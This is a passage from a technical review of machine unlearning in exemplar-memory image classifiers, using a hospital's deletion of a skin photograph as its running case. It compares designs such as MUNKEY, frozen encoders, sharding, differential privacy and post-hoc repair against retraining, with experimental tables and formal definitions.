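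Hsu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which fine-tunes the network on the retain set while raising its loss on noisy copies of the forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network had a test accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 93.3% for the retrained network. But at the largest noise size, it mislabelled 62% of the noisy copies, while the retrained network mislabelled 27%. An attacker could use that excess as a sign that the images were once in the training data.

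### Similar images that stay in the data

Membership inference does not measure whether someone can recover what a deleted image shows. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, using three datasets of 500 images built from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each dataset included three target images and five near-copies of each target, made by blacking out 5% to 30% of its small blocks of pixels. They then reconstructed training images from a trained network and measured how closely the results resembled the targets.

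Retraining from scratch without the targets sharply reduced the recovered images' resemblance to them when the data contained no near-copies, but the images still closely resembled the targets when near-copies stayed in the data. Xu and colleagues conclude that retraining can fall short of the definition of unlearning, which requires removing all of an example's influence.

That conclusion depends on counting what the network learned from the near-copies as the target's influence. The residual influence is zero by definition when measured against the retrained reference, because the network learned those details from images that are still in the data. U-LiRA would also detect nothing, since its shadow models would train on the near-copies with or without the target. The finding still matters to the patient, because if the hospital deletes one photograph and keeps a cropped duplicate, someone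 could still recover the picture even if the network scores perfectly on a membership test.

The experiment is small and the near-copies are artificial. Reconstruction may also be much harder with 10,000 photographs than with 500. As a remedy, Xu and colleagues removed similar images along with each target and retrained. Once they removed five per target, the recovered images no longer resembled the target, and accuracy on the clothing images was only 0.5% lower than after removing the targets alone. This rule is sensible for duplicates of the patient's own photograph, but if the similar pictures belong to other patients, the hospital would be deleting data that nobody had asked it to delete.

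## What have experiments found when exemplars are deleted from a trained classifier?

In the most direct test so far, Laguna and colleagues deleted entries from three image classifiers with editable memories and compared each with a version retrained without the deleted images. Two of the three still labelled nearly every deleted image correctly, far more than their retrained versions did. The third, MUNKEY (Machine UNlearning via KEY deletion), came much closer to matching its retrained version, probably because its training can store an image's peculiarities outside the shared weights.

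### How MUNKEY stores a training example

MUNKEY contains two image networks. The key encoder is a vision transformer that was pretrained on ImageNet and stays frozen. It turns every training image into a key, a fixed feature vector used only to find similar images. The backbone is a smaller transformer that learns to predict the diagnoses. It splits an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes these vectors together with an extra one called the exemplar token.

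Every training image has its own exemplar token of 128 numbers, and training adjusts the token along with the backbone's weights. If a melanoma looks like a mole, training can record the exception in that image's token instead of in the weights that all images share. The memory stores each image's token with a key, and this pair is the exemplar unit.

Laguna and colleagues randomly alter the inputs in two ways during training, so that the backbone learns to use both the image and the token. In some steps they replace either the patches or the token, but never both, with a learned blank. On DermaMNIST they blank the patches 30% of the time and the token 10% of the time. In a fifth of all steps they also replace the image's own token with an average of tokens from 2 to 16 similar images, which prepares the backbone for new patients, who have no token.

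These disturbances also let an image affect the shared weights. Under the DermaMNIST settings, the backbone processes an image without its own token in about 22% of steps. An error in those steps can't change the token, so it changes the shared weights.

To classify a new image, the program finds the four nearest keys and runs the backbone once with each of their tokens. It then averages the four sets of class scores, with weights from a softmax over the cosine similarities divided by 0.07. The small divisor makes the weights very uneven. If the withdrawn photograph is classified while it is still in the memory, its key has similarity 1, and if the next three keys have 0.8, its token gets 85% of the weight. Deletion removes the key and the token and takes practically no time.

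### Three memories after the same deletion

The first of the other two classifiers is an ordinary vision transformer combined with a memory of frozen keys and labels. Its score for class $c$ is

$$s_c(x) + \alpha \log p_c(x)$$

where $s_c$ is the transformer's own score, $p_c$ is the probability that the memory gives to the class, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight learned in training. Deletion changes $p_c$ but not $s_c$. Suppose training on the melanoma photograph has given melanoma a lead of 3 over mole in the transformer's scores, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The remaining memory would have to rate mole about 400 times as probable as melanoma to reverse the answer.

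Direct Key is a variant of MUNKEY without learnable tokens. It feeds the frozen key into the backbone, so training cannot adjust anything in the memory for a single image.

Laguna and colleagues deleted a random 10% of DermaMNIST's 7,007 training images from each classifier. For comparison they included a plain nearest-neighbour vote on the frozen keys, which has no trained part. These are averages over three seeds, and the spread between seeds was at most 2 percentage points, or 0.02 in AUC:

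| Classifier | Test accuracy | Retained images correct | Deleted images correct | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with memory, after deletion | 76.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.615 |
| The same, retrained | 76.8% | 100% | 75.5% | 0.493 |
| Direct Key, after deletion | 81.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.618 |
| The same, retrained | 81.8% | 99.3% | 80.1% | 0.483 |
| MUNKEY, after deletion | 81.1% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 0.522 |
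| The same, retrained | 80.8% | 97.5% | 80.1% | 0.505 |
| Nearest neighbours on frozen keys | 74.6% | 85.5% | 74.8% | 0.499 |

After deletion, the transformer with a memory still classified about 170 more of the 700 deleted images correctly than it would have after retraining without them. The difference was about 135 images for Direct Key and about 28 for MUNKEY. Direct Key and MUNKEY have nearly the same test accuracy, so on this dataset the learnable token has little effect on diagnostic accuracy and mainly changes how much of an image's influence deletion removes.

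The nearest-neighbour vote doesn't need to be compared with a retrained model, because deletion is exact when the encoder never trained on the deleted images. Its AUC of 0.499 is consistent with exact deletion, but its test accuracy is 6.5 points lower than MUNKEY's.

Laguna and colleagues summarize each comparison as an average gap, the mean absolute difference from the retrained reference on the four measures in the table. Deletion barely affects test accuracy and accuracy on retained images, so including them in the average makes the residual look small. Direct Key's average gap is 8.2 points, with gaps of 0.1 and 0.05 on these two measures and 19.3 and 13.5 on the other two.

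According to the same summary, MUNKEY outperforms methods that adjust an ordinary network's weights after training. It did so in most of the tests, but sometimes by very little. With only 2% of DermaMNIST removed, MUNKEY's average gap was 1.55 points, against 1.67 for a method that raises the loss on the forget set while training further on the retain set. On PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue, that method was slightly better, at 0.50 against 0.52. However, that method needs a little over two minutes of training per request on DermaMNIST.

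### A weak attack on a small residual

The Direct Key and MUNKEY figures come from a comparison of design variants in which Laguna and colleagues deliberately used a simple membership attack. It is a population attack that applies logistic regression to the loss, entropy, confidence and margin of the output, without shadow models. Even this attack detected Direct Key's deleted images, so its weakness matters little for that result. MUNKEY's AUC of 0.522 is less reassuring, because a per-example attack such as U-LiRA might do better.

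MUNKEY's residual appears even without a better attack. Laguna and colleagues ran the same comparison on six datasets, including BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes at low resolution. The figures in brackets are for the retrained references:

| Dataset | Direct Key, deleted images correct | Direct Key, attack AUC | MUNKEY, deleted images correct | MUNKEY, attack AUC |
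|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 100.0% (68.3%) | 0.773 (0.499) | 71.7% (70.6%) | 0.512 (0.501) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% (74.8%) | 0.690 (0.494) | 80.8% (76.1%) | 0.533 (0.499) |
| DermaMNIST | 99.3% (80.1%) | 0.618 (0.483) | 84.1% (80.1%) | 0.522 (0.505) |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% (92.5%) | 0.562 (0.501) | 93.4% (92.8%) | 0.515 (0.500) |
| BloodMNIST | 100.0% (98.4%) | 0.514 (0.493) | 99.5% (97.2%) | 0.507 (0.496) |
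| PathMNIST | 100.0% (98.9%) | 0.512 (0.499) | 100.0% (98.8%) | 0.508 (0.501) |

On all six datasets, MUNKEY after deletion labelled more of the deleted images correctly than its retrained reference did. If deletion left no residual, the chance of all six differences going that way would be 1 in 64. Only the CIFAR-10 gap is small enough to be comparable to the spread between seeds.

Direct Key labelled more than 99% of the deleted images correctly on every dataset. Its AUC ranges from 0.512 to 0.773 and is always higher on datasets where the retrained reference got more of the images wrong. On PathMNIST, a network that never trained on the deleted tissue images still labels almost all of them correctly, which leaves little for memorization to change. The low AUC there therefore doesn't mean that Direct Key's shared weights had memorized less. That forget set had about 9,000 images, so the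 1.1-point accuracy gap between Direct Key and the retrained network still amounts to roughly 95 images.

MUNKEY's learnable tokens gave no advantage on the two easiest datasets. MUNKEY's excess of correctly labelled deleted images was 2.3 points on BloodMNIST, compared with 1.6 for Direct Key, and the two were about equal on PathMNIST. Laguna and colleagues don't explain why.

On the harder datasets, larger tokens brought MUNKEY's accuracy on deleted images closer to that of its retrained reference, as the paper's account of the design would predict. With 64 numbers per token, MUNKEY labelled 88.0% of the deleted DermaMNIST images correctly, 8.0 points more than the reference. The gap fell to 3.7 points with 128 numbers in this series of runs, and to 2.6 with 256. On CIFAR-10 it also shrank at each step, from 0.9 to 0.3 points. Apparently, the shared weights store less of an image's detail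 when its token has more room for it.

Neither table can show influence through the key encoder, because the deletion-only model and the retrained reference share that encoder and its effect cancels out. This applies to Tiny ImageNet, whose images come from ImageNet, on which the key encoder had trained. Laguna and colleagues exclude such earlier training from their claim. They also ran a control in which they trained a small key encoder on 20% of the data and MUNKEY on the other 80%. The residual remained small, with 77.5% of deleted DermaMNIST images correct against 73.9% after retraining, so the pretrained encoder does not explain the low residual. But test accuracy fell from 80.6% to 74.4% on DermaMNIST and from 92.3% to 76.4% on CIFAR-10.

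### Refitting the output layer

A hospital with a classifier like Direct Key might hope to repair it after the deletion by retraining the last layer. Laguna and colleagues tested this kind of repair on vision transformers with no memory. The method, EU-k, freezes the backbone, resets the output layer and trains it on the retain set.

After deletion, the model still labelled 99.5% of the forgotten DermaMNIST images correctly, compared with 74.9% for a transformer retrained from scratch. The attack AUC was 0.693 after deletion and 0.489 after retraining. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten images was 92.6% after deletion and 47.0% after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 88.0% and 36.3%.

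Resetting the output layer made little difference. When Laguna and colleagues kept the old output weights and trained them further, accuracy on the forgotten images was 99.9% on DermaMNIST, 94.5% on CIFAR-100 and 92.3% on Tiny ImageNet. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's last-layer experiment, in which almost no memorization came from the output layer, and extends their finding from a convolutional network on one dataset to transformers on several.

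The AUCs on four of the datasets probably come from the simple attack too, because MUNKEY's AUCs are the same in the comparison with EU-k as in the comparison of variants. The accuracies don't depend on any attack, and they leave little doubt that refitting the output layer fails.

### Deleting one image at a time

Laguna and colleagues also tested deletions closer in size to a single patient's request than the removal of 700 images together. They deleted single CIFAR-10 images from MUNKEY, 20 in all, and retrained a reference model without each one. The models that were not retrained after the deletion labelled 19 of the 20 deleted images correctly, and the references labelled 18 correctly.

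The membership test ranked each deleted image among 50 others of its class by how much it looked like training data. The average percentile was 53.9 after deletion and 49.7 after retraining, where 50 is chance. With 20 images, that difference is almost no evidence that the two models differ. If an image's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 6.5. For a difference of 4.2 to be two standard errors from zero, each average would need about 380 images, though pairing the same images across models might reduce that number.

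Most CIFAR-10 images are typical of their class and would leave little residual in any design, so a random sample of 20 may include hardly any that the network memorized. Testing images with high memorization scores would require fewer deletions and would be closer to the hospital's hard case, the unusual melanoma.

The results with larger forget sets suggest that deleting fewer images doesn't reduce how much remains of each one. On DermaMNIST, MUNKEY's excess accuracy on the deleted images was 3.7 percentage points when 10% of the images were deleted and 4.1 points when 2% (about 140 images) were deleted.

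### Effects on similar images that stay

Deleting a unit can also change the diagnosis of other patients whose images had retrieved it. To measure this, Laguna and colleagues classified the retained images before and after the 10% deletion. They excluded each image's own key so that the classifier treated it like a new patient's image. They then grouped the images by how much of their retrieval weight had gone to deleted neighbours.

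Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.3% on DermaMNIST images that lost between a quarter and a half of that weight, and rose from 84.0% to 84.6% on those that lost less than a quarter. On CIFAR-10, no group's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. In a harsher test, deleting every image's nearest neighbour lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on DermaMNIST and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.

For a hospital, stable average accuracy suggests that deletion has few side effects, although the average can hide individual diagnoses that change in opposite directions. It doesn't measure the deleted example's residual influence, because the comparison is between the same model before and after deletion. A deleted melanoma example could still affect a similar patient's diagnosis through the backbone even if accuracy stayed stable.

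### Does the backbone keep a signal?

Laguna and colleagues tried to test the backbone separately. They removed the entire memory, so the backbone processed only image patches, and repeated the membership attack on the deleted images. The AUC was 0.508 on DermaMNIST and 0.510 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.502 and 0.503 for the retrained reference under the same conditions. They conclude that the isolated backbone "does not retain a measurable membership signal for forgotten samples".

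The backbone classifies poorly in this condition, however. Test accuracy fell from 81.1% to 37.7% on DermaMNIST and from 92.6% to 39.1% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy varied by 8 to 9 points between seeds. A network that misclassifies most images gives noisy outputs, which could easily hide a trace of one image that is visible in normal use. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that removing the memory changes the conditions the backbone was trained for, and they call the result a stress test.

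Two changes would make the test more informative. The experimenters could test the backbone with the learned blank that replaced the token in some training steps, which would keep conditions closer to those in training. They could also run the attack on Direct Key with its memory removed, since its shared weights evidently did memorize the deleted images. If the attack failed there too, its failure on MUNKEY would not be evidence that MUNKEY's weights retain nothing of the deleted images.

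The ordinary comparison, with MUNKEY's memory in use, is already evidence against the conclusion. After the deleted images' keys and tokens are removed, MUNKEY's accuracy on those DermaMNIST images is still about 4 percentage points higher than the retrained reference's. The difference must come from the trained weights or the remaining tokens. The shared weights are the more likely source, because during training an error on one image can't directly change another image's token.

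Deleting a whole class shows that the backbone's answer depends strongly on the tokens it receives. When Laguna and colleagues deleted all 5,000 entries of one CIFAR-10 class, the share of those images labelled correctly fell to 3.7%, compared with 0% after retraining. The nearest remaining tokens all belong to other classes and shift the answer towards those classes. Deleting a single melanoma photograph is different because other melanomas remain in the memory, and the backbone keeps the old label if it favours melanoma even slightly.

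### Tests on prototype networks

A brief literature search found no experiment that deletes prototypes from a ProtoPNet and compares the result with a network retrained without the images behind them. Donnelly and colleagues removed prototypes but measured only accuracy. The results for Direct Key and for the transformer with a memory suggest that the residual in a ProtoPNet would be large for unusual images, because its training also can store the details of one image only in weights and prototypes that many images share. This prediction is based on other architectures, and a ProtoPNet's patch comparisons might change the size of the effect.

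The question has a partial answer for class means. Dukler and colleagues note that a class-mean classifier over a frozen encoder forgets an example instantly, but is less accurate than a classifier trained on plenty of data. Their own system therefore gives the class means a weight of $e^{-n/100}$, where $n$ is the number of images used to train each component. The weight is 37% at 100 images and below 1% at 500. The plain nearest-neighbour vote on DermaMNIST also allowed clean deletion at the expense of accuracy.

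*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest design with learned features. The method averages the feature vectors of each person in the training data into a prototype and stores it in an external memory. The network is trained for a task other than recognizing the person, such as estimating an age group, so deleting one person's prototype doesn't delete a class. A hospital could likewise store one prototype for all of a patient's photographs.

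After deleting the prototypes, Fan and colleagues further train the network and its connections to the memory, using the retain set and one additional picture of each person to be forgotten. They do this because deleting a prototype doesn't necessarily remove the person's information from the network's weights. They report a favourable balance of accuracy and resistance to membership attacks, at up to 54.8 times the speed of retraining. These results reflect both deletion and further training, so they don't show how much deletion achieves alone.

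## Which designs prevent or reduce the residual influence?

A hospital that expects withdrawals can train the encoder without any photograph that might be withdrawn. Deleting a photograph's unit is then enough to remove its influence. If the encoder has to learn from those photographs, the hospital can confine each one's influence to a small part of the model, or add noise during training so that no single photograph has much influence. It can also train an ordinary encoder and repair it after each withdrawal, but these repairs aren't guaranteed to remove the photograph's influence, and several have made the model worse at classifying similar images.

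### A frozen encoder

Deletion is exact if the hospital chose its encoder before any deletable photograph arrived, because retraining would rebuild the same memory without the deleted entry. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this arrangement, in which the encoder is trained on public images and private images are stored only in the memory.

The argument holds only if the hospital also recomputes anything else that depended on the photograph. A plain vote among neighbours stores no such values, but refinements can add them. Geirhos and colleagues tested one that gives less weight to unreliable stored images. It classifies every training image by its neighbours and counts how often each neighbour contributed to a wrong answer. The weighting raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. But the method would also have classified the withdrawn photograph, which would have affected its neighbours'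 counts. The hospital would have to remove that effect from the counts and reclassify the images that had retrieved the photograph, which takes little computation.

Allowing instant deletion lowers accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, a nearest-neighbour vote reached 83.5%, while a linear classifier trained on the same encoder's features reached 86.3%. The hospital can also remove an example's influence exactly from the linear classifier, by retraining it from scratch on the saved features of the retain set. Avoiding even that short retraining therefore means losing 2.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet. The stored vectors take up little space. At 1,024 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, the 1.28 million ImageNet entries take up about 5 gigabytes, and 10,000 skin photographs would take up 41 megabytes.

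The loss in accuracy grows when the images differ from those the encoder learned from. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the vote was right 58.8% of the time and the linear classifier 71.3%. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a strong shift in the data may require updating the encoder. If the update uses photographs that may later have to be deleted, deletion is no longer exact.

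Tip-Adapter, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a small memory to CLIP. CLIP can already classify an image by comparing it with the written names of the classes, and Tip-Adapter adds the votes of a few labelled images per class:

$$s(x) = f(x)\,W^\top + \alpha\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,(1 - f(x)K^\top)\big)\,Y$$

The rows of $W$ are the feature vectors of the class names. The rows of $K$ are the stored image vectors, and $Y$ contains their labels. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength and sharpness of the vote. Deleting a photograph's rows from $K$ and $Y$ is exact if the hospital chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without using that photograph.

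A second version, Tip-Adapter-F, trains the rows of $K$ further to improve accuracy. During this training, an error on one photograph can change the rows of others, and deleting the first photograph's row does not undo those changes. The hospital can still achieve exact deletion by resetting every remaining row to its original CLIP vector and repeating this short training on the retain set.

### When the encoder has already seen the photograph

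A frozen encoder's own training data, such as a public image collection, might include the patient's photograph. Both the deletion-only model and the retrained reference would then retain whatever the encoder had learned from the photograph.

The hospital can avoid this by training the encoder on separate data, as Laguna and colleagues did in their control experiment. It would have to divide the data by patient, since pictures of the same lesion could otherwise end up in both sets, and it should search for duplicates. Deletion would not be instant for patients whose photographs train the encoder, because the hospital would have to retrain it if one of them withdrew. It should therefore train the encoder on data that nobody is likely to withdraw.

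An experiment with language models shows that the residual influence depends heavily on what the encoder was trained on. In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied a model that predicts the next word partly by itself and partly by looking up similar passages in a datastore. Each datastore entry contains a passage's feature vector and the word that followed the passage, so it works like an exemplar unit. The private data were about 500,000 Enron emails, and the encoder was GPT-2, a small language model, which in some cases was trained further on the emails.

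Huang and colleagues then tried to extract emails by prompting the model. They kept the 5,000 outputs that looked most like memorized text and counted those that closely resembled a real email. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts new emails, so lower is better:

| Encoder | Datastore | Reconstructed emails | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on emails | Emails | 656 | 16.12 |
| Trained on emails | None | 620 | 20.63 |
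| Trained on emails | Public text | 561 | 21.46 |
| Public data only | Emails | 591 | 18.41 |
| Public data only | None | 0 | 30.28 |

The last row shows the model that retraining would produce if everyone withdrew their emails. Emptying the datastore lowers the count from 591 to 0 with the public encoder, but only from 656 to 620 with the encoder trained on emails. Replacing the emails with public text lowers the second count further, but Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public text diluting the model's own predictions.

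Most of that residue comes from the part of the model that predicts words by itself, which a pure exemplar classifier doesn't have. Huang and colleagues used one encoder for the stored passages and another for the user's prompt. The prompt encoder also makes the model's own predictions. With a datastore of public text, they counted 451 reconstructions when only the prompt encoder had trained on the emails and 54 when only the passage encoder had. In the second case, the emails could affect the output only through the positions of vectors for unrelated public text. A deleted photograph can similarly affect a classifier through the positions of the surviving units.

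Huang and colleagues warn that other kinds of retrieval model may behave differently. A search found no later study that repeats the comparison on newer models.

### Sharding

If the encoder has to learn from deletable photographs, the hospital can limit how much it must retrain. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the standard method, SISA. The hospital randomly divides its 10,000 photographs into ten shards of 1,000 and trains a separate encoder, with its own memory, on each. All ten models classify a new image, and the program averages their scores. When a patient withdraws, the hospital deletes her unit. Because only one encoder learned from her photograph, the hospital retrains just that encoder without it and recomputes its memory.

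A withdrawal then takes about a tenth of a full training run. SISA can reduce this further by adding each shard's data in slices and saving the model before each new slice. Retraining can then resume from the last version saved before the photograph was added. But the hospital has to store and run ten models, and the method saves less time if the hospital handles requests in batches, because ten random withdrawals affect $10\,(1-0.9^{10}) \approx 6.5$ of the ten shards on average.

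Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. Dukler and colleagues measured this drop on seven image datasets, with small trainable modules on top of a shared frozen encoder. Their method, SAFE, lets some modules use data from more than one shard. It organizes the shards into closed groups, each with many images of a few classes instead of a few images of every class. Withdrawing an image requires retraining on its whole group, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of shards in the group. If each module instead drew on $d$ randomly chosen shards, the computation would grow with $d^2$, because the modules that had used the withdrawn image would each need different additional data for retraining.

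These are the average accuracies at equal retraining cost:

| Separately trained parts | SISA | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| 64 | 68.5% | 79.4% |
| 256 | 63.3% | 77.6% |

Training on all the data together gave 85.0%. Class means over the frozen encoder, which need no training, gave 77.0%, so even with SAFE, very fine sharding has almost no advantage over class means.

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On Caltech-256, which contains everyday objects, SAFE with 256 shards was only one percentage point less accurate than training on everything. On photographs of car models, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 36.2%, below the 41.0% achieved with class means. Dukler and colleagues suggest that sharding matters less when the frozen encoder already knows similar images. If they are right, skin lesions may be closer to the car models, and the hospital should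 use only a few shards.

Dukler and colleagues cite a result that sharding's exact guarantee can fail when deletion requests depend on the model. For example, if patients try the published classifier and those it misdiagnoses withdraw, the old models, which learned from the deleted photographs, help determine which photographs remain. Through that selection, the deleted photographs can still influence the retrained model.

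### Differential privacy

With differential privacy, all patients can contribute to one encoder, and the hospital needs no retraining for the first few withdrawals. In exchange, it accepts a bounded difference from retraining instead of exact equality. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by the presence of one example, and any set $E$ of possible encoders,

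$$\Pr[A(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in E] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, including or leaving out any single photograph barely changes the probability that training produces a given encoder.

The usual method for differentially private training, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, computes a separate gradient for every image in the batch at each step, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum. Shortening the gradients limits how much one image can change the weights, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

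The guarantee for the encoder extends to the whole classifier if the hospital rebuilds everything else from the retain set $R$. Let $B(f,R)$ be the procedure that does this for an encoder $f$. The deletion-only model is $B(A(D),R)$ and the retrained reference is $B(A(R),R)$. For any set $T$ of finished classifiers, let $E$ be the set of encoders that $B$ turns into a member of $T$. Then

$$\Pr[B(A(D),R)\in T] = \Pr[A(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(R)\in E]+\delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[B(A(R),R)\in T]+\delta$$

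The same steps work with $D$ and $R$ exchanged. If $B$ involves random choices, the inequality holds for each fixed set of choices and therefore also on average over them. The bound holds because $B$ uses only the encoder and the retained photographs, so the deleted photograph can affect its output only through the encoder.

An exemplar memory meets this condition once the hospital deletes the unit, since each remaining vector depends only on the encoder and its own photograph. Removing a photograph from a class mean has the same effect. In a ProtoPNet, the prototypes train together with the encoder, so the joint training would have to be private. The hospital would then repeat the projection and refit the last layer without the photograph. If it tuned any settings on the full data, the privacy calculation has to include the tuning.

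The bound weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows. Suppose $\delta$ is negligible and retrained models label the withdrawn photograph correctly in 75% of runs. Applying the bound to the 25% of wrong answers shows that the deletion-only model can be right in at most $1-0.25\,e^{-\varepsilon}$ of runs, which is 77.4% for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 90.8% for $\varepsilon=1$ and 99.99% for $\varepsilon=8$. An encoder with $\varepsilon=8$ may still leave little residual influence, but the guarantee does not establish this.

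For several deletions, the hospital has to apply the inequality once per photograph. After $k$ deletions, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ becomes

$$\delta_k = \delta\,\big(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big) = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, ten deletions give $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta_k\approx 0.00016$. From the 93rd deletion on, $\delta_k$ exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer bounds anything, but it is very weak well before that. The hospital can set a limit on deletions in advance and retrain when it reaches that limit. A patient who withdraws five photographs adds five deletions toward the limit.

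The noise also lowers accuracy. Dukler and colleagues tested a mixed version of SAFE in which each module uses its own shard normally and data from other shards only through private training. On photographs of car models, a version that could handle eight deletion requests before the whole group needed retraining reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for ordinary SAFE with eight parts. They recommend the private version when people choose their requests strategically.

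The loss probably falls mostly on rare lesions. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, including one photograph in the encoder's training can't change the probability of any outcome by more than $(e-1)/(e+1)\approx 0.46$. An ordinary network may learn a rare lesion almost entirely from one example, and private training limits this benefit along with the residual influence. The stored unit can make up for some of the loss because it keeps its full vote until the hospital deletes it, but that vote also means the classifier as a whole is not private before the deletion.

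### Repairing the encoder afterwards

If the hospital already has an ordinary encoder trained on the photograph, it can delete the unit and then try to adjust the encoder's weights to reduce the photograph's influence. It would then have to recompute the stored vectors by running every remaining photograph through the adjusted encoder, so it must have kept those photographs.

Some repairs change the features directly. Lee and colleagues pull the feature vectors of forgotten images towards those of retained images at four depths of the network, and train it further so that it still classifies the retained images correctly. They measure how much information the features still contain about the deleted ImageNet classes, on a scale where the retrained network scores 0 and the original scores 1. Their method scored 0.05, compared with 0.40 to 0.87 for nine earlier methods.

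However, test accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 73.8%, compared with 77.6% after retraining. The approach also suits whole classes better than single photographs. A retrained encoder would probably still place the withdrawn melanoma near similar lesions, so mixing its vector with those of unrelated images could make the photograph stand out.

A repair can also increase the error on the images closest to the deleted one. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) began by analysing linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable, with a repair that deliberately raises the loss on a deleted example $x_f$. Compared with retraining, the extra squared error on another example $x_q$ is roughly proportional to $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$, the square of the overlap between their feature vectors. If all vectors have length 1, an example with overlap 0.9 has nine times as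 much extra error as one with overlap 0.3.

They then trained a network on CIFAR-100, deleted half of the training images of couches, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Method | Test images, all classes | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Test couches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1% | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 1,559 s |
| Influence-function update | 71.5% | 70.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 30 s |
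| Raising the loss | 69.6% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 2 s |
| Random labels | 67.9% | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 154 s |
| Local teacher | 70.8% | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 227 s |

The influence-function update misclassifies a quarter of the couches that were supposed to stay in the data and still recognizes the deleted ones far too often, even though its overall test accuracy is only 0.6 points below that of retraining. In a hospital, these errors would affect the patients whose lesions look most like the one in the withdrawn photograph. In an exemplar classifier, those patients' photographs are also the neighbours used to classify similar new cases.

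Dolgova and Stich's remedy uses a local teacher, a small network trained only on the retained images closest to the deleted ones. They then train the full network to match the teacher's predictions on the deleted images. These predictions approximate those of a retrained network, so matching them should distort the surrounding region less. Using the nearest images was essential, since accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, much too low, when the teacher learned from random retained images instead. The method takes about a seventh as long as retraining, but it leaves a gap of about 6 points on both the deleted and the test couches. It also relies on the old encoder to find the nearest images.

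Perfectly removing what the encoder learned from the photograph might still not reproduce retraining, because the photograph may have prevented the encoder from learning something else. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* proves that this can happen, using a small artificial dataset. Each example has two clues to its label. One is a simple shortcut that is always right. The other is the product of two numbers, which points to the correct label in 99% of the examples and to the wrong one in the remaining 1%. The product is 99 times as large in that 1%, so the two groups cancel out on average.

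A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. If the 1% is deleted before training, the network learns the product, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. Deleting exemplar units from the first network can't make it use the product, because its encoder doesn't compute the product. Repair by random labels, even with further training on the retain set, leaves the shortcut 49.5 times as strong as the product. Raising the loss on the deleted examples eventually produces the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

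The proof works for any share of deleted data, but the smaller the share, the more extreme the deleted examples have to be. For one photograph among 10,000, the misleading product would have to be 9,999 times as large as in the others. The proof therefore shows that a single deletion could require new features, but it doesn't show that deleting an ordinary skin photograph is likely to require them.

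The same paper tested eight repair methods on a network trained on CIFAR-100, after deleting a fifth of the training data. To see whether the features were still useful, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a new output layer to recognize 102 kinds of flower. The retrained encoder reached 90.3%, and the original encoder, without any repair, reached 89.7%. Seven of the eight repaired encoders reached only 75.5% to 85.6%, further from the retrained encoder's result than the original was. The eighth, repaired with an influence-function update that barely changed the features, reached 89.7%.

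The unrepaired encoder differed from the retrained one on the deleted images. With a new output layer trained on the retain set and half of the deleted images, it recognized the deleted images at a different rate from the retrained network. The researchers also added features from retrained networks to one of the damaged encoders. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, whereas adding random features did not. But a hospital that had a retrained network would not need to repair the old encoder.

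## Does deleting the unit count as unlearning?

The standard the hospital applies determines whether it can tell the patient that its classifier has unlearned her photograph. The formal definitions compare the classifier with one trained without the photograph, but they differ in how closely the two must match and for which datasets the match must hold.

### Three formal standards

Let $A$ be the complete training procedure, which turns a dataset into a finished classifier with its encoder and memory. The full dataset is $D$, the withdrawn photograph is $x$, and $D\setminus x$ is the retain set. $U$ is whatever the hospital does to remove the photograph, such as deleting its unit. Exact unlearning requires that for every set $T$ of possible classifiers,

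$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,x)\in T] = \Pr[A(D\setminus x)\in T]$$

Call the left side $P_U(T)$ and the right side $P_R(T)$. The second standard, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, allows a margin between them. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives it as two inequalities:

$$P_R(T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_U(T)+\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_U(T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_R(T)+\delta$$

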